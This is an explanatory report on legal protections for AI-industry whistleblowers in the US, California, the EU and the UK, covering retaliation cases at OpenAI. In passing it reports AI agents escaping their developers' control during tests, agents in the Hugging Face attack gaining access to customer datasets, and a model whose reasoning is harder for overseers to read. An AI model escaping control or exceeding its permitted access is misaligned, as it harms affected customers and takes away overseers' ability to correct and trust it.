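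Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an employee can sue in federal court straight away and recover twice her lost pay, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires her to complain to the Department of Labor first, within 180 days. Dodd-Frank also covers private companies. However, its ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, because the Act defines a whistleblower that way. The Supreme Court held this unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, said he lost his job because he had reported suspected securities violations to senior management, but he had not told the SEC. He could not rely on Sarbanes-Oxley either, as he had missed its deadline.

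The ruling penalises staff who report internally first, as most employers ask. If the company dismisses them before they reach the SEC, they are protected at best by the weaker of the two laws. An employee with a securities concern who wants Dodd-Frank's protection should write to the SEC before telling their employer, or on the same day.

A safety problem becomes a securities problem if the company misleads investors about it. Suppose a developer raises money by claiming that its model passed every required test when it failed one. A tester who reports this may be reporting fraud. If the company told investors nothing about its tests, the same failure probably falls outside both Acts. Securities law can also apply to confidentiality agreements. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI staff wrote to the SEC claiming that the company's agreements broke SEC rules, one of which forbids agreements that stop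 people from reporting securities violations to the agency.

### State law and section 1102.5

Other private-sector employees depend mainly on state law. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Courts may also let an employee sue if her dismissal violates a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that even lawyers struggle to predict when such a suit will succeed.

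New York and Illinois offer broader protection, covering employees of any company who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Both states have also adopted laws on frontier AI. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, mirrors those that California and New York adopted in late 2025.

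California's law matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids retaliation against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law. She can report it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Employers may not adopt policies that prevent such reports, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out. The section applies even if reporting the problem is part of the employee's job.

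Section 1102.5 has two large gaps. It does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. It also does not cover reports of dangerous conduct that is legal. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that users could, with a little effort, get a model to provide very effective help with a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who alerts the government.

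### Whom California's SB 53 covers

California filled part of this gap in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The act covers frontier developers, which AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

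In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. More developers probably qualify now because newer models tend to use more computing power, but developers do not always publish how much their models use.

Any employee can safely report a breach of SB 53, because SB 53 is a state law and section 1102.5 therefore applies. This protection is useful because SB 53 imposes several duties on developers. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially misleading statements about whether they do. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death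 or serious injury. If a large developer omits a test that its framework requires, as in the invented case, any employee who reports the omission has a good claim to protection.

When a reported danger involves no violation of the law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who works on a model's speed and happens to notice a danger probably does not. LawAI suggests that the definition could extend to anyone who works on information security, because critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights, and expects that the courts may have to decide. SB 53 has no explicit rule on warnings that employees give as part of their job. However, it defines covered employees by their duty to deal with these risks, so an employer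 could hardly argue that such warnings are unprotected.

The danger must also be extreme. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price does not count as damage. The model must contribute in one of these ways:

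- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes some odd results. A risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, and a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may not either. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out is excluded, whatever its scale. The statute also sets no minimum probability, so a tester who sees a 1% chance of a disaster cannot know whether a court would call the risk material.

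Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect employees who go to journalists, and LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

The legislature changed these limits before passing the bill. The draft that LawAI reviewed earlier in 2025 covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, but set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final version halved the threshold and covered only employees. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

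San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law's final wording leaves out thousands of junior staff, freelancers and board members. The objection is sound for freelancers but too strong for junior employees, who can still report breaches of the law.

### What SB 53 requires developers to do

Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice at work and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or send everyone a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it. It must not enforce any contract or policy that prevents a protected report. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the duty to post notices because employees need reminders of their rights.

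Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. The monthly update fills that gap, but only for concerns serious enough to qualify or for alleged breaches of SB 53.

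The word "reasonable" leaves companies a lot of room. LawAI points out that the legal department could run the process and that nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only a dozen covered employees know about a problem, identifying the reporter may not be difficult. An employee can use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her belief is honest but poorly founded and someone identifies her, she may have used the process correctly and still have no claim under SB 53.

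A large developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A lawsuit by the employee would worry the company more, because a court can award damages and legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

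### How California has used the law so far

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the employee reports the office has reviewed. Until then, outsiders have almost no information about these reports. No employee appears to have publicly relied on SB 53 by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because the employee reports are exempt from California's public records law.

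Enforcement depends heavily on insiders. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so it must rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Only an insider can report that a published document is false, but outsiders can notice when one is missing. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

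California's biggest case against an AI developer relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

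The case could widen protection for whistleblowers even though it is not about them. If the courts agree that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is unlawful under these older laws, an employee who warns about poor safeguards would be reporting a violation of state law. Section 1102.5 would then protect her without requiring her to predict 50 casualties. No court has ruled on this yet, but an employee can already cite the lawsuit as a reason for believing that such testing is unlawful.

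### The bills in Congress

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect private-sector AI workers who warn of a substantial and specific danger to national security, public health or public safety. They could report inside or outside the company and would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. They could also go to court even if they had signed an agreement to arbitrate disputes privately.

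In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the text's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also prefer the amendment's wording, which covers contractors as well as employees. A third proposal, the bipartisan draft Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section, but Sayidali and colleagues say it follows best practice only "to an extent". They rate Grassley's original bill as the strongest of the current proposals.

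None of these was law on 20 August 2026. A proposed amendment may be left out of the defence bill, and the two chambers often settle the final text only in December. Until the president has signed a version that contains these protections, AI staff should assume that they do not have them. The Great American AI Act was further from becoming law, as it was still a draft. Any federal law could also change the law in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

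Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, argue that an ideal statute would also cover outside evaluators and explicitly protect duty speech, meaning concerns raised as part of someone's job, so that a company could not dismiss a safety tester's warning as "merely doing their job". It would also compensate whistleblowers for lost shares as well as lost wages. According to self-reported figures, engineers at Anthropic receive roughly half their pay in shares or similar rewards, so restoring only their salary would leave much of the loss uncompensated. Ganz and Koch have both campaigned on these bills, but the gaps they describe are visible in the existing statutes.

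### The European Union

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, every private employer with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. National laws had to require this by December 2021 for employers with 250 or more workers and by December 2023 for smaller ones. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An impartial person or department must follow up the report, and only staff authorised to handle reports may know the reporter's identity, unless the reporter agrees to disclosure or the law requires it.

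The Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of their connection with the whistleblower. Staff can report to a public authority without first reporting internally.

The range of breaches they can report is narrower. The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, data protection and financial services, including breaches that are very likely to happen but have not happened yet. EU countries can add more areas. AI was not on the list, so Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the Directive to infringements of that Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026.

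Article 87 also covers many warnings of danger, because the AI Act imposes safety duties on developers. Those that develop the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer that ignores evidence that such a model can escape may well be in breach, and a tester who reports this need not estimate how many people the escape would hurt. But if the developer has studied the risk and made a defensible decision to accept it, there may be no breach to report.

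The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on it, describe it as the world's first specialised whistleblowing channel for AI. The tool accepted reports about the AI Act for eight months before Article 87 applied. During that time, the Directive protected people who used the tool only if their concern also fell within an area the Directive already covered.

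The Directive also protects some people who go public, under conditions that OpenAI summarises for its European staff. One condition is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. Publishing a dangerous model's weights could pose such a risk. People who meet the Directive's conditions are not liable for revealing trade secrets if they reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach.

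Countries implement the Directive through their own laws, so the details differ, including whether employers and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A tester employed in San Francisco cannot count on these protections, even if her company sells the model in Europe.

A developer with staff in both California and the EU can meet the main deadlines with one procedure if it acknowledges every report within seven days, sends an update each month, gives a substantive answer within three months and informs the directors every quarter. It should do this for all reports, because the officer who opens an anonymous message often cannot tell which country it came from or whether the sender is a covered employee.

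### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or an existing or likely danger to anyone's health or safety. They must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. They can report to their employer or the relevant regulator, but must meet much stricter conditions to go to the press. Contracts cannot take these rights away, and many contractors count as workers. Unlike EU law, the Act does not generally require employers to have a reporting channel.

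### How serious a danger should be

A law that protects only reports of illegality is easy to apply because everyone can look up what the law forbids, but it works badly in a field where legislators have not yet decided what to forbid. SB 53 also covers catastrophic dangers, but employees must then estimate how dangerous something is, which nobody can do well. A tester who watches a model escape in 9 of 40 runs knows how often it escapes, but not whether it would then sit idle, copy a few files or shut down a hospital's network. LawAI fears that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

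SB 53 has a further gap because it lists only certain ways a model can cause a catastrophe. LawAI imagines a company that learns its model gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks, and then publishes false test results. LawAI was discussing a draft of the bill, but the final list also omits explosives. An employee who reported this probably could not rely on SB 53, no matter how many deaths she feared.

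The main alternative is the "substantial and specific danger" standard. Sayidali and colleagues stress that federal employees have worked under it for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The standard still excludes vague fears. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and what kind of harm it would be. A tester with logs of nine escapes and a release date ten days away could address each of these points, but a colleague who just thinks that AI is moving too fast could not.

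Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets. If a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a developer could obtain a rival's methods by hiring one of its engineers. Published details of a dangerous capability could also help attackers. But these are reasons to limit who can receive a report, not to raise how serious a danger must be before reporting it is protected. LawAI suggests that legislators could protect a wide range of warnings while requiring staff to send them to a designated government office that can keep them secure.

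US trade secret law would also have to change. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee in Illinois who gives an agency test logs showing a danger that breaks no law might therefore keep her job but still be sued for revealing trade secrets. A law that broadly protects reports of danger should extend the immunity to all the reports it protects.

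Critics of a broad standard also expect weak claims. An employee who sees dismissal coming could raise a safety concern to gain legal protection, and agencies would spend time on reports that lead to no action. Companies might respond by showing test results to fewer people, which would weaken internal checks. The reasonable belief requirement excludes some poor reports, and an employer can still dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated misconduct.

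There is little evidence on how large these costs would be in AI. Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries, in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. This is evidence that insiders notice a great deal, but not that a broad legal standard produces better reports than a narrow one. Even so, New York, Illinois and the UK apply broad standards to employers of every kind, and AI companies employ only a tiny share of the workers covered. A broad standard with a confidential recipient seems the better choice, provided the recipient has staff who can read a test log.

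Even the broad standard would not cover some of the things that worry AI staff. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents gained access to five customer datasets, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so a warning about it might not have counted as one about public health or safety. Grassley's bill would add national security, which would cover an attack on a power grid or a defence contractor but perhaps not one on an ordinary company.

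### One warning under each law

Suppose a tester believes a model can escape from its test environment. She is an employee of a large frontier developer and works where the law applies. No harm has happened yet, and she has not gone to the press. In the middle column of the table, the company has followed its own rules. In the right-hand column, it has broken its published safety framework by hiding a failed test from its review board.

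| Law | She reports only the danger | She also reports the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (publicly traded companies) | No | Only if she reasonably believes the company has misled shareholders |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Only if it also concerns a securities violation and she has told the SEC |
| California section 1102.5 | Only if she reasonably believes the danger involves a breach of some law | Yes, because a breach of the framework violates SB 53 |
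| California SB 53 | Only if she has reasonable cause to fear more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| New York and Illinois general laws | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition or if the omission breaks a law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence-bill amendment (proposed) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific; national security also counts | Yes, on the same condition |
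| EU Directive with AI Act Article 87 | Probably, if she reasonably suspects that the company is neglecting its duty to assess and reduce risks | Very likely, since hiding a test suggests a breach of that duty |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes, if she reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | Yes, on the same condition or if the omission breaches a legal obligation |

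The hidden test strengthens her position under most of these laws. An employee worried about a danger should therefore check whether the company has also broken its safety framework, misled someone or missed a reporting deadline, and include that in the same report. In California, this can determine whether she is protected at all, especially if she does not work on safety.

A contractor with the same evidence would have no protection under either Californian law unless she could persuade a court that she was really an employee. She would be protected under New York and EU law, often under UK law, and under the defence-bill amendment if Congress adopted it.

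## Preventing retaliation and judging whether it has happened

An employee whom whistleblower laws clearly cover may still keep quiet. Her contract may seem to forbid the report, most of her savings may be in her employer's shares, or she may need the job to stay in the country. If she reports a danger and then loses her job, she has to show that the report contributed to the loss, and her employer holds most of the evidence.

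### What keeps staff silent

Every AI company needs confidentiality agreements, since a rival could save months of work by learning how the company trains its models. The law limits these agreements, but many define confidential information as almost everything a person learns at work. An employee without a lawyer may assume that this includes a failed safety test.

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it covers even opinions and facts that are already public. Companies often ask departing employees to sign one in exchange for severance pay. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed one in 2017. When she published a critical memoir in March 2025, Meta went to an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting it. The arbitrator enforced her promise and did not rule on whether the book was true.

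An arbitrator is a private person who decides a dispute in place of a court. Many employers require new staff to agree to arbitration. It can be faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, but there is no jury and almost no right of appeal, and an employee may never learn that a colleague complained about the same manager.

Shares give an employer more power over employees. AI companies pay much of their staff's income in equity that vests over several years, after which it normally belongs to the employee. In a privately held company, though, she can usually sell it only when the company arranges a sale. If the employer decides who may take part, it can prevent her from selling her vested shares for years, even though she still owns them.

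A foreign employee who is dismissed may also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone in the US on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Some employers explicitly threaten workers over their immigration status. In a case that reached California's Supreme Court in 2023, a bartender complained about unpaid wages, and the bar's owner dismissed her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities.

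Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they hire from one another, so a rumour that a researcher leaks information can end their career in the field. The researcher may never find out who started the rumour.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its models became more powerful. The company asked him to sign an exit agreement that included a promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he could lose his vested equity as a result. Press reports valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

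*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made the terms public in May. The promise lasted for life, and anyone who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. This helps explain why the public had heard so little from people who had left.

The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from share sales. Altman's signature was on some of these documents, which made his claim not to have known harder to accept but does not prove that he had read the clause. The documents also showed that the company had given some departing staff only seven days to decide on a long and complicated agreement.

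Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. In June, after CNBC reported that former staff faced tighter limits on share sales than current staff, OpenAI gave both groups equal access to the sales.

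The clauses are documented, and OpenAI conceded that they should not have existed. Nobody has shown that the company ever carried out the threat, but it didn't need to, because most people will not risk their savings to find out whether an employer will follow through. In July 2024, several U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

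### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo also signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 withheld their names. The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full, asks AI companies to accept four principles:

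1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide an anonymous process through which current and former staff can reach its directors, regulators and an independent expert body. Staff must be able to verify that the process is anonymous.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
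4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. The hotline meets part of the second principle, but reports go to the company rather than to a regulator or an outside expert. OpenAI had already accepted most of the first principle when it withdrew the exit terms.

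Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details about the dangers they had in mind. The complaint is reasonable, but OpenAI had released former staff only from their promises not to criticise it, so they still had to keep its secrets. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because a single employee could decide that the internal process had failed and publish the company's methods. A company could more easily promise not to punish people who take confidential material to a regulator or an agreed expert body.

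### How an employee proves retaliation

An employee who sues for retaliation generally has to prove that the law protected her report, that the people who punished her knew or suspected she had made it, that they harmed her at work, and that the report helped to cause the harm.

In the invented case, the tester's report delayed a release by 15 days. Suppose that five months later the company cuts 5 of the 30 jobs in her department. Her previous manager had ranked her 8th, but a new manager ranks her 27th, and she loses her job. Her report is protected because omitting the test breached the company's safety framework, and losing her job is plainly a harm.

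The new manager's knowledge is harder to prove because she reported anonymously. If he did not know who complained, he cannot have punished her for it. Her lawyer obtains a message in which the old launch manager told him that she had "cost us two weeks". The message shows that he knew, and together with the sudden fall in her ranking it suggests a causal link.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley and California law, the report only has to be a contributing factor in the decision, not the main reason for it. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have made the same decision without the report. The company could meet this standard if it had ranked all 30 people on the same recorded results and her results had got worse. It would probably fail if the new ranking depended on the manager's opinion of her attitude.

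By contrast, an employee who claims under US federal anti-discrimination law that she was fired for complaining must usually show that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. If the evidence on that question is evenly balanced, she loses, whereas under the contributing-factor test the employer would lose once she had shown that her report played a part in the dismissal.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that the employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Trevor Murray analysed the market for bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had praised his work, recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals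 court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors they had to find that UBS intended to retaliate.

All nine justices disagreed with the appeals court, holding that an employer that dismisses someone because of a protected report breaks the law even if it acts without hostility and thinks, for example, that clients would be more comfortable with somebody else. This rule suits disputes at AI companies, where an executive may sincerely see a persistent safety researcher as a poor colleague.

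In February 2025, the appeals court set the verdict aside again, by two votes to one, because the judge had told the jurors that Murray's report need only have "tended to affect" UBS's decision to dismiss him. The court required proof that the report actually affected the decision, so Murray faced a new trial thirteen years after his dismissal.

| Law | What the employee must show about the cause | What the employer must then show |
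|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The report was a contributing factor | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway |
| California section 1102.5 and SB 53 | The same; under section 1102.5, punishment within 90 days of a report creates a presumption in her favour | The same |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only that she reported and then suffered harm | That it had justified grounds |
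| UK law | For dismissal, that the report was the only or main reason (the employer may have to prove its own reason if she has worked there for two years) | For lesser harm, that the report had no material influence |

Employers seldom admit to retaliation, so courts look at how soon the punishment followed the report, whether the employer skipped its usual procedure or changed its explanation, and how it treated others who did what the employee was punished for. Timing alone is weak evidence, especially if a manager had recorded the problem with the employee before the report. The treatment of comparable colleagues is often the most revealing evidence, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to discover.

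### Why duty speech is hard to protect

In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect a prosecutor's memo about errors in a search warrant application, because writing it was part of his job. The ruling concerns public employees, but private employers have used similar reasoning under some employment statutes.

Congress later extended the protection of federal whistleblowers to reports made in the course of their duties, but made retaliation harder to prove for those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. California's section 1102.5 also covers reports made as part of an employee's job, and in the bartender's case the state's Supreme Court held that it can protect a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation. This matters to safety testers because their managers have often seen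 the same results.

Even when the law protects what employees say as part of their job, retaliation can be hard to prove. A tester who files a critical report every week will always have filed one shortly before a dismissal, whatever the reason for it, so the timing is not evidence of retaliation. An employer can also legitimately dismiss a tester whose results are often wrong, or who sends them to people who should not have them, and it may describe an unwelcome warning as wrong or improperly shared.

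A good way to distinguish retaliation from discipline for misconduct is to ask how the company would have treated the same conduct if the employee had shared good news. If testers routinely send results to an outside evaluator by private message, but only the one who sent a damaging result loses her job, the use of a private message is probably not the real reason.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also dismissed a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, and that both dismissals were over alleged leaks.

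The blogger thezvi gives Aschenbrenner's version of events in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner says that the document he shared was a brainstorming paper on safety and security, and that he removed anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for highly general AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says that he had earlier sent some of the directors a memo he wrote on the company's weak protection against foreign spies, and that the human resources department gave him a warning for it. By his account, when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure.

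If his account is accurate, the memo was a contributing factor, because it was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned. But he would still have had difficulty proving the first element. In 2024 California had no law on frontier AI, so section 1102.5 would have covered even an accurate memo only if he had reasonably believed that the weak security broke some existing law.

OpenAI could reasonably forbid staff to send even harmless internal plans to outsiders, since it cannot rely on each employee's judgment of what is harmless. Its case would depend on how it treated other employees who shared internal material. Researchers in the field often exchange drafts, and the public does not know whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for doing so.

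### Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would have let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She reportedly doubted that the company could keep this material away from teenagers and thought its measures against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI told her she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

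An employer has to investigate a discrimination complaint even if the accused person has raised a safety concern, but such a complaint would also make a convenient pretext for retaliation. The evidence that could decide between these explanations is not public. It would include the date of the complaint, the investigator's findings and how the company treated other executives it found to have discriminated. Her objections might qualify for protection under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that the product would break child protection law, but probably not under SB 53, which requires a catastrophic risk.

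### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, around 1 October 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang managed safety programmes. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, one of two outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to the company's safety bodies, and OpenAI responded publicly the next day.

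*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). NPR also saw an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the recommendations in the letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

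The researchers give more detail, though only from their side. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but did not identify a specific message or put anything in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They write that her inbox and the executive's appeared as one, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If so, the IT department should have a record of her request, and the executive could confirm the rest.

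On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal published more details of the investigation, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In early September, The Information had described the design of Astra, an OpenAI model whose reasoning is harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

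Some of the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three researchers deny leaking to The Information and point out that its article harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Korbak and colleagues also mention rumours about a memo for the directors, which OpenAI never raised with them.

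OpenAI had good reasons to investigate. Details of a new model's design are among its most valuable secrets, and nobody can check afterwards what a disappearing message contained. Its fear of spying was also reasonable. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, an allegation he denies. Most employers would see grounds for dismissal if OpenAI can show that one of the researchers gave an outsider unpublished details of Astra without permission.

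OpenAI has so far published no such evidence, though. Disappearing messages make a leak harder to rule out, but they are a common precaution among people who discuss security. The researchers say they acted within their jobs. They also say that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it. These claims are specific enough for OpenAI to confirm or refute.

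A court applying the retaliation test would easily find that OpenAI knew the researchers' views, since they had argued openly inside the company for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that dismissal harmed them. The obstacle is showing that they made a protected report. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups. He thinks there probably should not be one, and he reserved judgment on whether the dismissals were right. Korbak's conversations with METR are therefore weak ground for a claim, even though OpenAI had invited METR in.

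Their internal warnings are a more promising basis for a retaliation claim. Balesni had discussed the loss of readable reasoning with directors and senior executives. As safety researchers, the three may well be covered employees under SB 53, which counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk. But they would have to identify a warning about a specific and substantial danger, rather than a general argument about how to design models, and show that it contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would reply that it dismissed them for how they handled information and would have dismissed anyone else for the same conduct. To prove this, it would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

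Based on public information, the three would probably struggle to win a whistleblower case, mainly because of whom they talked to. A weak legal case does not make the dismissals fair. OpenAI gave at least one of them no written reason, and apparently let suspicions circulate that none of them had a chance to answer.

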